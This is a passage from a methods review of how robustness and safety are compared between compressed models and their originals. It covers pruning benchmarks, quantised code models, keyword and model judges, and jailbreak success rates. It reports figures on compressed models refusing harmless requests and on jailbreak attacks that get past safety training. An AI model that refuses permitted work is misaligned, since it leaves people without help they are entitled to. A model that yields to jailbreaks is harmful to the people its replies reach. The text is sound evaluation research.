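In the first two rows, fine-tuning removed nearly all of a large advantage. In the last two, S2AP's choice of weights was slightly worse, but its final result was still better, so its new fine-tuning probably produced the gain. The comparison lacks a control that combines the original choice of weights with S2AP's fine-tuning.

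The SVHN results vary much more, from a loss of 5.10 points to a gain of 11.19. The largest gain, for HYDRA on a WideResNet at 99 per cent sparsity, arose during fine-tuning, not from choosing better weights. Before fine-tuning, the original network was ahead, with 40.57 per cent accuracy against 38.84 for the S2AP network. Fine-tuning lowered the original network's accuracy to 31.24 per cent and raised the S2AP network's to 42.43. The reported spreads of about 1 point don't explain changes this large.

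The choice of the limit $\gamma$ could also have inflated the gains, because Piras, Zhao and colleagues tried six values at 90 per cent sparsity and kept the one with the highest robust accuracy. If this had mattered much, the gains on CIFAR-10 should be larger at 90 per cent sparsity than at other sparsities, but they average 0.7 points in both cases.

Differences between implementations are a bigger problem than any of these. The S2AP paper and the earlier benchmark both applied the original HARP to ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 90 per cent sparsity and tested it with AutoAttack at 8/255. They started from almost equally robust parents, but robust accuracy went from 49.36 to 49.47 per cent after pruning in the S2AP paper and fell from 49.48 to 45.40 per cent in the benchmark. That 4-point difference is larger than S2AP's gain in the same setting, which was 0.87 points. Comparing pruning methods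 this precisely requires the same code, parents and fine-tuning for every method.

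## Comparing compressed language models

Comparing language models raises the same problems as comparing image networks, and several more that are specific to text. Text is discrete, so an attacker has to replace a letter or a word and cannot make a small change like brightening a pixel slightly. The attacker can use gradients to find candidate replacements but still has to try them.

Text also has no single distance measure that defines a small change. Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, translated programming tasks into German and back. One task, to check whether a list of values "has any none value", came back as a check whether the list "has no value". Changing a few letters produced a different task, while rewording a whole sentence can leave a task intact. A threat model for text therefore has to list the allowed kinds of change, and someone has to check that the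 changes preserve the meaning.

A language model's outputs are also open-ended. Tests can show whether a program it writes works, but for most replies the success of an attack has to be decided by a judge, which may be a person, a list of keywords or another language model. A misclassified adversarial image proves that a network failed, but a judge can mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one, so measured robustness can be too low as well as too high.

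### Twelve code models before and after quantisation

Fang and colleagues tested three sizes each of LLaMA, DeepSeek-Coder, CodeGen and StarCoder2, from 350 million to 33 billion parameters. They quantised the models to 4 or 8 bits, though their main table does not say which it covers. The models wrote Python programs for the 164 problems of HumanEval and 378 problems from MBPP. Two further datasets, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, apply many more tests to the same problems. Fang and colleagues changed the wording of the problems in three ways:

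- Character level: up to five random letters became capitals.
- Word level: each suitable word had a 15 per cent chance of giving way to a synonym.
- Sentence level: the text went through German and back.

These changes test how well a model handles ordinary variation. None of them comes from a search for wording that makes a particular model fail, so a model that handles them well may still fail under such a search.

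The quantised model lost less accuracy than the original in 65 of 126 comparisons, more in 54, and the same amount in seven. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantised models are often more robust, but if the 119 unequal comparisons were coin tosses, a split at least this uneven would occur more than a third of the time. Each problem also appears in two datasets, so the comparisons are not independent, which further weakens the evidence.

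The result also depends on the dataset:

| Datasets | Quantised more robust | Original more robust | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP and MBPP+ | 43 | 25 | 4 |
| HumanEval and HumanEval+ | 22 | 29 | 3 |

The quantised models' share is 51.59 per cent in the abstract but 59.72 per cent in the conclusion. The higher figure matches their share on the MBPP datasets alone (43 of 72).

The original LLaMA models were more robust in 15 of their 18 HumanEval comparisons. The quantised 1-billion-parameter LLaMA was more robust than its original in all six MBPP comparisons but only two of six on HumanEval. On MBPP, quantisation increased the robustness of the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek and the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen in every comparison, and reduced that of the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA in every comparison. The kind of change also mattered for CodeGen on HumanEval, where the original models were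 always more robust to changes in capitalisation and the quantised ones were always more robust to synonyms.

Fang and colleagues suggest that rounding acts as a regulariser and makes a model rely on more robust features. Noise during training can do this, but they quantised their models after training, so the rounding could not affect what the models learned.

They also added random noise to the weights, and the quantised models mostly withstood more of it. This tests resistance to damaged weights rather than to altered inputs. The comparison may also be uneven, because they added noise only to parameters with gradients, and the library they used normally switches gradients off for quantised weights.

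### What the relative robustness score hides

To compare the two versions, Fang and colleagues divide one fall in accuracy by the other. With $a$ for the share of problems solved with the original wording and $r$ for the share solved after the change, their relative robustness score is

$$\mathrm{RRS}=\frac{a_b-r_b}{a_c-r_c},$$

where $b$ is the original model and $c$ the quantised one. A score above 1 means that the quantised model lost less. They say that the score accounts for differences in clean performance, but it compares falls in percentage points and makes no such adjustment. These invented cases show what can go wrong:

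| Original, before and after (%) | Quantised, before and after (%) | RRS |
|---|---|---|
| 60 → 50 | 40 → 32 | 1.25 |
| 60 → 50 | 5 → 0 | 2 |
| 60 → 64 | 60 → 62 | 2 |

By this score, the quantised model is more robust than the original in all three rows. In the first, it loses a fifth of its correct answers, while the original loses only a sixth. In the second, it ends up solving nothing, yet it counts as twice as robust as the original. In the third, both models improve, but the original improves more.

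Differences in clean performance were probably a minor problem in this study, because quantisation lowered it by only about 0.4 per cent on average at 8 bits and 1.2 per cent at 4 bits. Small denominators are a bigger problem. One HumanEval problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a quantised model that loses only one or two problems can produce a huge ratio. The 2-billion-parameter CodeGen scored 5.999 with synonyms on HumanEval+, which fits a net loss of six problems for the original model and one for the quantised model. One more failure by the quantised model would have halved the score. The four accuracies and a paired count of problems would be easier to interpret.

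### When the judge is wrong

Safety tests measure how often a model helps with harmful requests, including requests worded to get round its training (jailbreaks). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish the true criterion for a harmful reply from the judge that stands in for it. Suppose a share $h$ of replies is truly harmful. If the judge catches a share $t$ of those and wrongly flags a share $u$ of the rest, the measured rate is

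$$m = t\,h + u\,(1-h).$$

Compression can change $t$ and $u$ as well as $h$. A keyword judge looks for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as harmful, so it miscounts nonsense. In this invented example, each model answers 100 harmful requests:

| Reply | Original | Compressed | Keyword judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 80 | 65 | Safe |
| Harmful help | 20 | 15 | Harmful |
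| Incoherent text | 0 | 20 | Harmful |

The judge's count of harmful replies rose from 20 to 35, but the actual number fell from 20 to 15. The compressed model refuses less and also helps less.

Real compressed models do produce more nonsense than their baselines. For *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025), five linguists rated replies to 1,067 prompts, labelling gibberish and repetition separately as errors. For Llama 3.1 8B, unsafe replies rose from 7.36 per cent at 16 bits to 13.45 per cent at 2 bits, and errors rose from 0.69 to 6.28 per cent. If a judge had counted errors as unsafe, the measured rise would have been 11.7 percentage points instead of 6.1.

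Keyword judges also can't distinguish replies that sound willing from replies that help. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) compares 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Qwen3-4B on 426 harmful prompts, with added text designed to exploit the quantised version. The 4-bit model complied 35 percentage points more often when judged by keywords, but 14 points more often when judged by a model, because many of its replies were only superficially compliant.

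Model judges make mistakes too. In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) tested Qwen2.5-3B on 562 harmful requests, supplying the opening words of a compliant reply to each. According to a model judge, 4-bit quantisation raised harmful continuations by 6.2 points. Based on human labels, the rise was 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6.0 to 33.4. Kaya thinks the results differed mainly because a length limit cut many replies short. Kaya, the only human labeller, counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to help, while the judge tended to require the harmful content itself. Other people might have labelled the replies differently.

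Researchers should therefore use the same judge for both models and check its labels against human labels separately for each. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), a study of models with whole layers removed, checks its keyword judge on 240 replies from unpruned, pruned and retrained models. A human labeller who did not know which model wrote each reply agreed with the judge on 92 per cent of them. That is a good check, but a pooled figure can hide a difference between models. Agreement would also average 92 per cent if it were 97 per cent on replies from the unpruned model and 87 per cent on an equal number from the pruned model.

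### Harm, needless refusal and ability

A model can become less harmful because it has lost the ability to do anything. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) gives these figures for ordinary pruning of Qwen2.5-7B. SparseGPT and Wanda are pruning methods that use sample text to identify which weights matter.

| Version | Jailbreak success (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Average ability score (%) |
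|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 7.7 | 0.4 | 71.2 |
| Wanda, 20% sparse | 9.3 | 0.8 | 70.4 |
| SparseGPT, 50% sparse | 17.3 | 1.1 | 58.1 |
| Magnitude, 50% sparse | 5.7 | 1.2 | 24.6 |

Magnitude pruning at 50 per cent sparsity produced the model with the lowest jailbreak success rate, but that model solved none of the test problems in mathematics or programming. SparseGPT at the same sparsity preserved much more of the model's ability but more than doubled the jailbreak success rate.

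A model can also appear safe because it refuses everything. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), one comparison method eliminated unsafe replies but refused every harmless request. Kaya found a milder case in Llama 3.2 3B. The 4-bit version complied with 34.8 per cent of 400 jailbreak prompts, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original. But it also refused 15.2 per cent of harmless requests written in the same style, up from 9.5 per cent, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

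Each comparison needs separate figures for compliance with harmful requests, refusal of harmless ones and general ability. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single score that combines accuracy, jailbreak resistance, privacy, energy use, memory use and speed. This score may help someone choose a model for a small device, but a gain in accuracy could hide a loss of safety within the total.

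### Fixed prompts and repeated attempts

Many studies test the full-precision and compressed models on the same list of jailbreaks. Prompts developed against the full-precision model are only a transfer attack on the compressed one, so its resistance to them is weak evidence of safety.

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, reused the same precomputed attack text on every model to save computation. The attack succeeded on 9 per cent of 100 harmful requests with the original Llama 2 7B and 35 per cent after magnitude pruning to 50 per cent sparsity. With Wanda at the same sparsity, the rate was 13 or 24 per cent, depending on the sample text used for pruning. If the replies were judged correctly, a higher failure rate on reused text is good evidence of lost safety, since a tailored attack could only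 find more failures. But Chhabra and Khalili judged replies by keywords, which may have counted some nonsense as failures. The magnitude-pruned model failed by this measure on 60 per cent of requests without attack text, compared with 16 per cent for the original.

Giving each model the same number of attempts doesn't make the attacks equally strong either. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose one model complies with any given prompt 10 per cent of the time, and another always complies with a tenth of the prompts and always refuses the rest. Both score 10 per cent on a single attempt, but after ten attempts the first scores 65 per cent and the second still scores 10 per cent.

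Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied the randomness of one model's replies to 100 harmful prompts. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the probabilities for individual prompts changed a lot. Compression might also change these probabilities. In Kaya's forced-opening test, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B varied more from one reply to the next than the original did, so an attacker may gain more by retrying against the compressed model. Reports should give the success rate for a single attempt and for several larger numbers of attempts.

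### Why the safety studies disagree

Kharinaev and colleagues compared several quantisation methods on two models. These are the shares of replies to the 1,067 prompts that a model judge rated safe:

| Version | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 93.1 | 84.8 |
| QUIK, 4 bits | 93.3 | 76.4 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 89.5 | 83.1 |
| QuIP#, 4 bits | 84.4 | 79.5 |
| AQLM, 2 bits | 89.0 | 77.9 |
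| QuIP#, 2 bits | 84.3 | 70.1 |

QUIK was the safest 4-bit method for Llama and the least safe for Mistral. Llama was safer with AQLM at 2 bits than with QuIP# at 4, so using fewer bits did not always reduce safety.

Kadadekar (2026) tested 45 quantised versions of six models with up to about 7 billion parameters in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In nine versions, refusal of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points, while text quality improved or stayed within 2 points of the baseline. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit methods. The largest falls are less certain because they depend on how refusals were labelled. The 68-point fall probably comes from keyword-based labels, since refusal changed by at most 51 points in any GPTQ version under the model judge's labels. For one Mistral version, the refusal rates from keywords and from the model judge differed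 by 65 points. A second model judge agreed with the first on 90 per cent of 11,470 labels, but no people checked either judge's labels.

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested Llama 3.2 3B and got different results. In Kadadekar's tests, AWQ and GPTQ lowered refusal by 23 and 21 points. In Kaya's, AWQ did not significantly change compliance with jailbreaks, and GPTQ lowered it by 5 points. They used different prompts and judges, and different software can round the same model differently. Their results were closer for Q4_K_M, a format of about 5 bits per weight. By the model judge's labels, it changed refusal by less than 3 points in Kadadekar's six models, and it caused no significant shift in Kaya's two.

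Kaya's experiments may explain such conflicts. An 8-bit version, which should behave almost exactly like the original, changed the judge's label on 3 to 10 per cent of forced-opening prompts without significantly changing the overall rate. Individual changes are therefore weak evidence of harm. For the 4-bit Llama, Kaya replaced the rounding errors with shuffled or random errors of the same size. Jailbreak compliance fell by an average of 1.1 points across six such versions, compared with 10.3 points for the real one. Single versions varied widely, from −7.3 to +6.5 points. Halving the real errors still lowered compliance by 5.8 points and barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text.

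The effect therefore seems to depend on the pattern of rounding errors, and two 4-bit versions of the same model can differ in safety. Kaya ran these controls on only two models of about 3 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

There is less evidence on pruning, but it points more clearly to harm. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removing layers lowered the refusal rate for unsafe requests in every model family, from 66–97 per cent to 29–51 per cent. Retraining did not always repair the damage. After pruning and one kind of retraining, which used no safety examples, the Qwen model's refusal rate fell from 97 to 50 per cent for unsafe requests and from 51 to 6 per cent for harmless ones.
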